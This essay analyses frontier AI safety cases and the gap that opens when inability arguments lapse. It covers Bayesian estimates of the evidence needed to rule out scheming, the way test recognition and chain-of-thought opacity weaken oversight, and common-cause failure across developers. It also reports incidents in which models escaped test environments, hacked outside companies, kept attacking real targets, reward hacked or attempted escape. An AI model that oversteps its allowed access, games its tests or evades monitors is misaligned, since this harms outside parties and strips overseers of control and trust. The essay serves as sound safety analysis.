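# When no convincing safety argument exists for frontier AI: the risks and the possible responses

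## What a frontier AI safety argument is and how it can lapse

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each new model, the developer has to decide whether to let its own staff use it (internal deployment) and whether to release it to the public. The decision is hard because a model might cause severe harm, such as by helping a small group build a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems without being asked to. For years developers tested each model, found it too weak to do such things, and released it.

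A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on relying on fixed design rules. Companies had followed the rules without thinking through the safety of the whole system. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to make decisions. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners think they work.

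### The four parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope. Buhl and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use.

The objective is what the developer has to show. In the example, the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million a year. That figure is a risk threshold, the level of risk above which a developer or regulator will not let a model go ahead. The arguments are the claims that together imply the objective. In the example, the claims are that the model's abilities stay below a set of red lines and that a model below them could not cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence supports those claims, and can include test results, a record of how experts chose the red lines, and a report from outsiders who tried to draw dangerous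 behaviour out of the model. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, including who has access and what monitoring is in place. It also limits how long the case lasts. The example allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software and for some extra training, after which the developer must write a new case.

None of the evidence in the example measures a probability of one in ten million, so the argument has to infer that figure. If the experts drew the red lines in the wrong place, the conclusion could be false even if every test result were accurate. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be good enough, even for near-term systems.

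### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible safety arguments into four categories and illustrates them with reasons why a robber would not steal a diamond.

An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause serious harm, even with every restriction removed. A control argument is the claim that the model might do harm if left free, but that the restrictions and monitoring around it prevent this. A trustworthiness argument is the claim that the model could cause serious harm but reliably will not. It depends on alignment, the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. In a deference argument, people accept an AI adviser's judgment that another AI system is safe, on the ground that the adviser's judgment is at least as good as a human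 expert's. Somebody must first have shown that the adviser is trustworthy.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these families of argument in roughly that order as models grew more powerful. Control, trustworthiness and deference are all replacement arguments, meant to show that the risk is acceptable once a model has dangerous capabilities.

### Why inability came first and why it expires

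To make an inability argument, a developer first asks a red team, a group that thinks like an attacker, to list the ways a model or someone using it could cause a catastrophe. Since nobody wants to test directly whether a model can build a bioweapon, the team designs harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. One proxy that Clymer and colleagues suggest is correctly answering more than half of a set of questions about bioweapons development. Engineers train the model on human demonstrations of the task to bring out any ability it has. If it still fails by a wide margin, the developer concludes that the model cannot yet cause the catastrophe.

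This approach is attractive because it requires only capability tests, so nobody needs to understand the model's inner workings or predict how it would behave. Clymer and colleagues judged that developers could run such tests without new research, and that the tests alone could support a strong claim of safety. The British government's AI Safety Institute, AISI (since renamed the AI Security Institute), took a similar view of the models of 2024. It held that arguments from capability tests were sufficient because those models lacked the capabilities behind risks such as irreversible loss of human control.

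Clymer and colleagues, though, rated the tests weak on one measure, how well the argument carries over to more powerful systems. Much of what makes a model useful also makes it dangerous. They reason that a system able to do half of the cognitive work in a large economy could probably also earn enough money online to keep copies of itself running. Six outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case make the same point in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind cited the absence of certain abilities as a ground for safety, but customers want some of them, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, and developers work to add them.

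An inability argument lapses when the model passes the test for a dangerous capability, because the developer no longer has a reason to say that the model cannot cause the harm. A pass does not show that the model can cause it, since answering questions about weapons is much easier than making one.

The argument can also lapse without the model passing a test, if people stop trusting that its failures show it lacks the ability. A developer can show that a model has an ability by demonstrating it once, but to show that the ability is absent, the developer must rule out that the model was holding back, or that better prompting, better supporting software or more training would have brought the ability out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It cites 2025 documents in which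 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each warned that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models.

### The argument gap

The argument gap is the period after an inability argument lapses and before a replacement convinces informed outsiders. Three situations fit that description, and they call for different remedies.

In the first case, no argument exists. AISI wrote in 2024 that it was "not yet possible" to build full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than those of the day. Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting control, trustworthiness or deference, and thought that breakthroughs might be necessary. Two years later, the position had only partly improved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any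 frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, but still describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, acknowledges that the company could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and says that it relied heavily on security measures during research and had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody has settled what evidence would rule out misaligned behaviour, so a company may have several parts of a replacement argument without having a complete one.

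In the second situation, an argument exists but its support is weak. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example, although it was an inability argument. It concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. The reviewers praised the clarity of the case but disputed the premise that severe harm would require both. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In both cases, a single change that ordinary oversight let through caused the harm without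 any stealth.

The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks because its losses fell short of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage exceeded that threshold, which is enough to put the premise in doubt. The reviewers found little support for the related claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, beyond a short analogy with human employees.

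*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) later reworks the same case, adding control measures and other safeguards. Many objections that would defeat an argument based on inability alone then matter less, and the assessors saw a strong case for dropping the inability argument altogether. The argument from safeguards would then replace it, but the evidence for those safeguards would have to pass the same kind of review.

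In the third situation, the safety argument persuades insiders, but outsiders cannot check it. DeepMind's reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, but they had little contact with the company beyond some clarification at the start and comments on a draft near the end. They had no hazard analysis and no description of the system DeepMind had in mind. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model. DeepMind may have good answers to these questions.

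When no safety argument exists, the remedy is research, and when the evidence is weak, the remedy is better evidence. When outsiders cannot check the evidence, disclosure might be enough without any new science. Developers therefore have an interest in presenting weak evidence as if it were only confidential, and outsiders without access cannot tell the difference. Outsiders will also never all agree. AISI listed wide disagreements among researchers, including over whether sufficiently capable models would try to subvert the measures that keep them safe.

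### Unproven safety and proven danger

A developer's failure to show that its model is safe does not mean the model is dangerous. Suppose the risk threshold is a one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year, and the evidence only narrows the model's risk to between one in a billion and one in a thousand. The true risk could be above or below the threshold.

The Singapore Consensus points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst that a model might do, so a clean test record can mislead. Reports of alarm need the same care. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news outlet Axios. Such reports are good evidence that the companies have not convinced all of their own staff, but much weaker evidence about how the models would behave after release.

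When the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, someone must still decide whether to proceed, and waiting is also a decision with consequences. The company may already be using the unreleased model internally, and if the model is harmless, the public goes without its benefits unnecessarily. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, meaning whether those who want to proceed must show that the model is safe or those who want to stop must show that it is dangerous. The safety-case tradition puts this burden on the developer. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, and conclude that sufficiently advanced systems should not be deployed until an adequate safety case exists.

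### What the first safety frameworks promised

Developers made a similar promise by agreeing to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's general plan for managing the risks of all its models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the history. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Sixteen companies made the commitment to publish at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

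The early frameworks were conditional. Each company named dangerous capabilities in advance and tested its models for them. If a model came close to having one, the company would add protections, and if those were inadequate, it would halt deployment or, in some circumstances, development. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. ZDNET's *OpenAI unveils new safety plan for frontier AI models* reported that the company would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. In December 2025, METR counted nine of twelve published policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, though Anthropic has rewritten its policy since.

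The promised response to an argument gap was to stop, but that promise depended on the company's own judgment of whether its safeguards were adequate, and their adequacy is what a replacement argument has to establish. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model with "High" capabilities until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A developer that is too easily satisfied with its safeguards will never conclude that it has to stop.

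Stopping is also only one of five responses open to developers and governments:

- They can pause training or release until better evidence arrives.
- They can restrict access, so that only selected users, or only the developer's own staff, may use a model or some of its capabilities.
- A regulator can grant provisional approval on incomplete evidence, with a duty on the developer to supply the rest and a power to withdraw permission.
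- Either can lower the standard of proof, meaning how confident one must be that risk lies below the threshold before going ahead.
- A developer can make a relative-risk argument, the claim that a release is acceptable because total risk would be no lower without it, usually because competitors offer something similar.

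## Why a replacement argument may not be ready in time

An argument gap starts when the inability argument lapses and ends when a replacement argument is ready. If the replacement were ready first, there would be no gap. Faster AI progress lengthens the gap by making it start earlier, and slower safety research lengthens it by making it end later.

A period without an accepted safety argument tends to start on the developer's own schedule, since more training or better tools will usually make a model more capable. Nobody can schedule its end in the same way, because that depends on research that may not work and on reviewers who may not agree. An accepted argument can also stop being valid. If a stronger model crosses the next threshold before reviewers have accepted an argument for the last one, a second such period begins before the first has ended.

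Around the start of 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported a prediction by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR told the outlet that the industry was "not at all" ready for what would follow. Shlegeris was roughly right, given the warnings that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI issued in 2025.

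### The lapse of the cyber argument for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during development as well as before deployment. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find unknown flaws in well-defended real systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out a sophisticated attack given only a broad goal.

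OpenAI could therefore develop a model under lighter protection for as long as it could say that the model was incapable of such attacks. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* attributed the announcement to several days of preliminary tests and assessments by outside experts. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) stressed that this was a warning and not a final verdict. The distinction matters little for the safety argument, because the inability argument lapsed once OpenAI could no longer rule out the capability.

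OpenAI now had the model but no inability argument and no finished replacement for that argument. It moved Astra's development into isolated environments and paused internal work that fell short of its new security rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It would run smaller experiments to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

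On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here's why it matters* reports that, in the same announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated* lists the safeguards: training Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber features to selected testers at first.

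By OpenAI's own reckoning, then, the gap lasted 25 days. That is a short time, and the company that judged the safeguards adequate had also set the threshold and wanted to release the model. Outsiders began their own checks much later. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, eleven weeks after the declaration. One of them, Apollo Research, is to put a team of six inside the company for four months to test four claims:

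- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Demanding tests do not bring such behaviour out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they do not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion. The assessments also concentrate on how models behave during training and internal use, so outsiders will learn less from them about whether a hacker could misuse Astra.

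### How strong the evidence would have to be

A developer can test its defences against hackers by hiring people to attack them. Showing that a model is not scheming is much harder, because a scheming model would try to look harmless. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, tried to work out how much evidence that would take.

He had in mind a future AI that beats top human experts at virtually any task that can be done remotely. He wanted the company building it to have less than a 0.25% chance, over its whole lifetime, of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. If the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all looked favourable, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that it was scheming to about 3%. He thought there was only about a 15% chance that the evidence would turn out that well.

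A 3% chance of scheming means odds of about 1 to 32, and a 0.25% chance means odds of 1 to 399, so the odds have to fall by a factor of about 12 (Greenblatt writes 13 to 1).

By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the model is honest divided by its probability if the model is scheming. The developer therefore needs to observe something 12 times as probable from an honest model as from a scheming one. Suppose an honest model always passes a certain test. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 12 only if a scheming model would fail about 92% of the time, even though it is trying to pass.

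Several weaker tests could together provide equally strong evidence. Two tests with likelihood ratios of 3.5 to 1 would be enough if they were independent, since 3.5 times 3.5 is a little over 12. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a trick that gets a scheming model through the first test will probably get it through the second.

The developer could also leave the 3% unchanged and make a control argument, which would have to show that the restrictions around the model would stop about eleven out of every twelve scheming models from causing a catastrophe. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a company could not reduce the risk even tenfold this way and stay competitive. He put the chance at 25% for a fourfold reduction.

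This calculation depends on one researcher's judgments, and its result changes a lot with them. Starting from 0.75% instead of 3% would reduce the strength of evidence needed to about 3 to 1. Keeping the 3% but accepting a target of 1%, which Greenblatt found reasonable, would have the same effect. The calculation may also overstate the difficulty, because it treats any uncontrolled scheming model as a catastrophe. But it allots the entire 0.25% to scheming, while Greenblatt wanted that allowance to also cover theft of the model and the seizure of power by company insiders. He thought that preventing theft alone would probably require security good enough to keep out the most capable states, and that no company was likely to achieve this within four years.

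From this he forecast that companies had less than a 20% chance of making such a safety case if they built the expert-beating AI within four years. He also predicted that no company would voluntarily stop for lack of one. The four years run until 2029, so the forecast is still open. OpenAI's publications since then fit the forecast. In November 2026, the company had new safety cases for training but did not yet fully trust alignment to prevent harm.

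A developer may be able to make a convincing safety argument for one risk long before it can do so for another. Joshua Clymer, lead author of the 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, thinks companies could already give high assurance against people using today's models to make chemical or biological weapons. His evidence is that Anthropic's safeguards held up against thousands of hours of attacks by fairly skilled contractors. He expected high assurance against extinction-level threats from AI far beyond human ability to be at least five years away.

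### Why test results now count for less

A test's likelihood ratio falls sharply if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a scheming model recognises the test worth 12 to 1 half of the time and behaves perfectly whenever it does. It will then pass more than half of the time, and a pass will be worth less than 2 to 1. Even if the model recognises the test only one time in ten, a pass is worth less than 6 to 1. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block them from going further.

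Tests can also miss a problem because nobody thought to look for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It used the failures to build new tests before restoring limited access. That was sensible, but the evidence arrived after internal deployment had begun.

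Saturated tests, on which models already score close to the maximum, are a different problem. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in 2023, and models matched human experts on it within a year. Lab-Bench, a biology benchmark, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. A developer whose tests are saturated has to test its countermeasures instead, but countermeasure tests were rudimentary and had no common standard when Transformer reported on the problem.

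Many safety researchers worry most about losing the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a person or a second model can read it. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is much easier to catch than one that leaves the plan out. Monitorability, as researchers call this quality, is valuable because it could expose a scheming model that passes every behavioural test. According to the Romanian Mediafax report *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledged in early September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

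Developers can damage monitorability by accident. If an automated grader has access to the chain of thought when assigning rewards, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a higher reward. OpenAI found that graders had such access in some training runs for models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. It saw no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

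OpenAI has also lost some of the people who worked on this problem. It fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a commentator who credits two of them with leading an influential paper on monitorability. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers called that a pretext and said they believed the company had fired them for their safety advocacy.

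Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a rule that would prevent this gap. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), in Greek, reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria at the first level would focus on monitorability, because OpenAI had found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. That finding is also a problem for the proposal, since the evidence will tend to get worse as a model approaches the level at which the developer has to produce it. OpenAI also left open how the rule would be enforced.

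### Whether part of the gap is one of method

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It cited "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". On this account, rigorous safety cases are difficult to make because the technology keeps changing in ways that engineers cannot predict.

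Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think some of the difficulty comes from how AI researchers have approached safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they object that AI safety cases take their name from an established practice but leave out much of its substance. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, assess and control the risk from each, and change the design where necessary. AI researchers have mostly written arguments about a finished model at the moment of deployment. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the argument.

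If AI developers skip all this, the nuclear and aviation precedents give them no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI. They also risk what assurance engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely endorses a decision already made. Greenblatt similarly worries that asking researchers to write a case for safety will push them to argue that the model is safe when they should be collecting evidence about the risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

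OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 partly address this criticism. They apply during training, well before release, and cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how the safety case is reviewed. A colleague outside the authoring team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

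A dissent report is a good defence against paper safety, provided that its author is free to be blunt about a colleague's project. However, the people with a veto all work for OpenAI, though the guidelines also call for auditors to have enough access to check the case. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not internal or external deployment. Feakins and colleagues criticise other AI researchers for dividing the work in this way, because a decision at one stage can create a hazard at another.

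Better methods would shorten the gap in some places. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case had no hazard analysis to work from, and DeepMind could have written one without a scientific breakthrough. But better methods will not produce a test that a scheming model fails 92% of the time. A developer that adopts these practices today also cannot apply them to a model it has already trained.

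### Whether AI can do the missing safety work

Optimists reply that if AI systems can speed up AI development, they can speed up safety research as well, so the replacement argument could arrive sooner. In Clymer's account of how this might work, developers start with a system that they have good reason to trust on a limited range of tasks. That system helps to build and check a slightly more capable one, which developers can then trust to do the same for the next. He thinks that with a couple of years of careful research, developers could be more than 90% confident, and perhaps more than 95%, that a superintelligent system was safe. Those figures are well short of the 99.75% that Greenblatt's target implies.

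Greenblatt estimates that help from AI could give developers about six extra years of safety research, on assumptions he considers optimistic. He assumes one year with AI that triples the pace of research and one year with AI that multiplies it by ten, with half of the benefit lost to delays and to the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular. About five of the six years come from the tenfold systems. But those systems would be capable enough to need a safety case of their own, at least to show that they were not sabotaging the research. Greenblatt doubts that they would be much less likely to scheme than the expert-beating AI they were helping to make safe. Most of the time saved therefore depends on a safety case that developers would not yet have.

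OpenAI has also warned that, as AI takes over more of the research, people may struggle to monitor or direct it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI already uses automated AI investigators in its safety work to examine suspicious activity that its monitors pick up. Help Net Security reports that the company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

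How far people can trust this work depends on what it produces. In November OpenAI described using teams of its strongest models to attack its own containment by trying to reach the live internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. When a team finds a way out, engineers can confirm the hole and fix it without trusting the models. When the team finds nothing, the containment may be sound, or the models may have missed a hole or concealed one. A safety case needs the attacks to find nothing, and the developer can rely on that result only if it already has good reason to think the models were trying.

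## Why several developers can lose their safety arguments together

When OpenAI lost its inability argument for Astra in August 2026, a worried customer could in principle have bought from another company. That would have helped only if the other company's safety argument still held, and the leading developers' arguments share many of the same parts.

### What the leading developers share

Several developers have models of similar ability, so they can lose their inability arguments within months of each other as their models gain the same dangerous capability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match its own at finding and exploiting security weaknesses. OpenAI had an interest in presenting its problem as industry-wide, but others expected much the same. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise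 concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, quotes a former State Department official who expected that by early 2027 there would be a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, a model Anthropic had called too powerful to release widely.

The companies also train their models in similar ways. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to collect the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to one of its research models, and noted that current frontier models show reward hacking. Any developer arguing that its training produces trustworthy models has to address this problem.

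Several companies also hire the same testers. Irregular, a startup, tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* puts its staff at roughly 45. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. If its method misses a type of problem, several companies' evidence has the same gap.

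Finally, the companies all depend on monitoring their models' chains of thought. OpenAI says that its monitors, had they been running, would have caught a serious incident in July more than a day before it reached another company. Anthropic used its models' written reasoning to work out why they had misbehaved. If a researcher showed that models can easily leave incriminating reasoning out of their chains of thought, both companies would lose this support for their safety arguments at the same time, even though their models had not changed.

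A safety argument stops being convincing when people discover a flaw in it, and the flaw may have been there for a long time. Publishing the flaw then casts doubt on the safety arguments of every company that uses the same technique, usually before anyone can find a substitute.

### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers call this pattern a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several components that engineers had counted on to back each other up. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had 13 emergency generators in 2011, and one tsunami disabled nearly all of them. Multiplying the generators' separate chances of failure would have given a very small probability that they would all fail, but that calculation is valid only if the failures are independent.

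In an invented example, each of three developers has a 20% chance of losing its safety argument in a given half-year. If the causes are independent, the probability that all three lose their arguments in that half-year is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that half of each developer's 20% chance of losing its safety argument comes from one shared cause, such as the failure of a monitoring technique that all three use. This cause has a 10% probability and would invalidate all three arguments. In the other 90% of cases, each developer has about an 11% chance of losing its argument for independent reasons, which keeps its total at 20%. The probability that all three lose their arguments is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³, or about 10%.

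| Part of each developer's 20% that comes from the shared cause | All three lose their arguments | If one has lost, the other two have as well | Nobody loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 4% | 51% |
| A tenth | 2.6% | 13% | 53% |
| Half | 10% | 51% | 63% |

If only a tenth of each argument's risk of failure comes from a shared cause, the chance of losing all three arguments more than triples. Adding a fourth developer would cut the chance of losing every argument to 0.16% if the failures were independent, but would leave it at about 10% if half the risk came from a shared cause. Adding companies therefore gives little protection if they all use the same methods.

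The last column shows that sharing makes quiet periods more common, because developers lose their arguments together rather than at different times. A run of half-years in which nobody loses an argument is therefore not evidence that the arguments are independent.

Nobody has measured how large the shared part is for AI developers. The incidents of 2026 offer a first, rough indication.

### What four companies disclosed

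On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI later called it a "warning shot". It conceded that the models had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks, that its monitors had not been running on those tests, and that an internal team had seen some early signs in late May.

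Anthropic responded by searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. It conceded that better checks and real-time monitoring could have exposed the problem sooner, and that one model had kept attacking after recognising that its target was probably real. Even so, it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions a fourth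 incident that Anthropic reported later, after a researcher had resigned over safety.

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported two further cases, one in tests by Irregular and one in tests by AISI. On 5 August Meta reported that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside service, and blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular", according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.

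Google came last, on 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports Google's view that this was not misalignment, since the model had stopped each time it realised the systems were real. Google also thought the incidents did not require public disclosure, because they had not harmed the companies.

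### One shared weakness or several mistakes

Counting each disclosure separately exaggerates the evidence. Irregular says that its customers' incidents all came from one underlying issue, which it has fixed. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, distinguishes between four companies each losing control of a model, which would be evidence of what models can do, and one badly configured test, which is a problem of managing a supplier. In early August the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two companies' disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Two more companies then disclosed incidents, but these came from the same fault and so added less evidence than they seemed to.

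The Irregular cases were nonetheless a common-cause failure, with the shared fault in the test environment rather than the models. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to begin its review on 23 July, and Anthropic found its incidents within a day. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved. The faults dated from April and May, but the four companies learned of them within about a week at the end of July. The public heard about them over seven weeks, as if they were separate failures.

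Each company, working alone, could easily have missed the fault. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had at least a 90% chance of seeing no incidents.

The supplier's mistake explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they behaved differently once they got there. Of Anthropic's three models, the oldest carried on attacking, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Irregular's account is also a little too simple, since it traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three. Irregular has an interest in presenting the problem as small and closed, and its customers have an interest in attributing it to Irregular.

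Two sets of evidence remain if Irregular is left out. OpenAI itself ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and there the models got around controls that were in place. AISI's tests were also separate from Irregular. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access to copy the conditions of a real attacker, and had told the models which networks they could attack, but it still recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI says that two of them involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the other company as Anthropic. AISI had not told the models how they could use the internet, and it acknowledged that this may have contributed.

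Three testers with different arrangements all saw models overstep. Each had told the models to win a difficult hacking challenge and had weakened the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. That left containment as the main protection, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop the models at once. AISI was the quickest, noticing after three days and then containing the activity within about an hour. This is good evidence that the developers share a weakness in containment and monitoring during tests.

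The evidence for a shared tendency in the models themselves is weaker. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. One supplier's mistake could hardly explain that many. But the total includes tests in which the companies tried to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment it could solve only by escaping. Some people at OpenAI also regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off.

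None of this shows that the companies' models share a hidden goal. Anthropic saw no sign in its incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI traced its models' behaviour largely to cheating on a test. The sample is also skewed, because it contains only companies that looked for such incidents or heard about them from somebody else. The defence analyst Gregory Allen told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found its hacks "because they started looking for them". A developer that has disclosed no incidents may not have looked for any.

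These incidents are direct evidence that restrictions and monitoring failed, so they mainly weaken control arguments. The companies can repair these safeguards, but until they have done so and outsiders have checked the repairs, a developer cannot cite its test environment as proof that it can contain a more capable model.

### What changes when every developer has the same problem

An ordinary product recall works because buyers can use something else, such as another car, while the manufacturer fixes the fault. A business that left OpenAI after July because of how its models behaved in tests could have switched to Anthropic, Meta or Google, but each of them soon had an incident of its own. The alternatives might still have been safer, but the business had no good way to tell.

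Shared flaws are also a problem for regulators. Nobody can yet measure a model's risk precisely, so regulators would naturally compare each company with the most careful one instead. If that company has the same flaw as the others, the comparison is useless, because a model can match the best in the industry and still be too dangerous.

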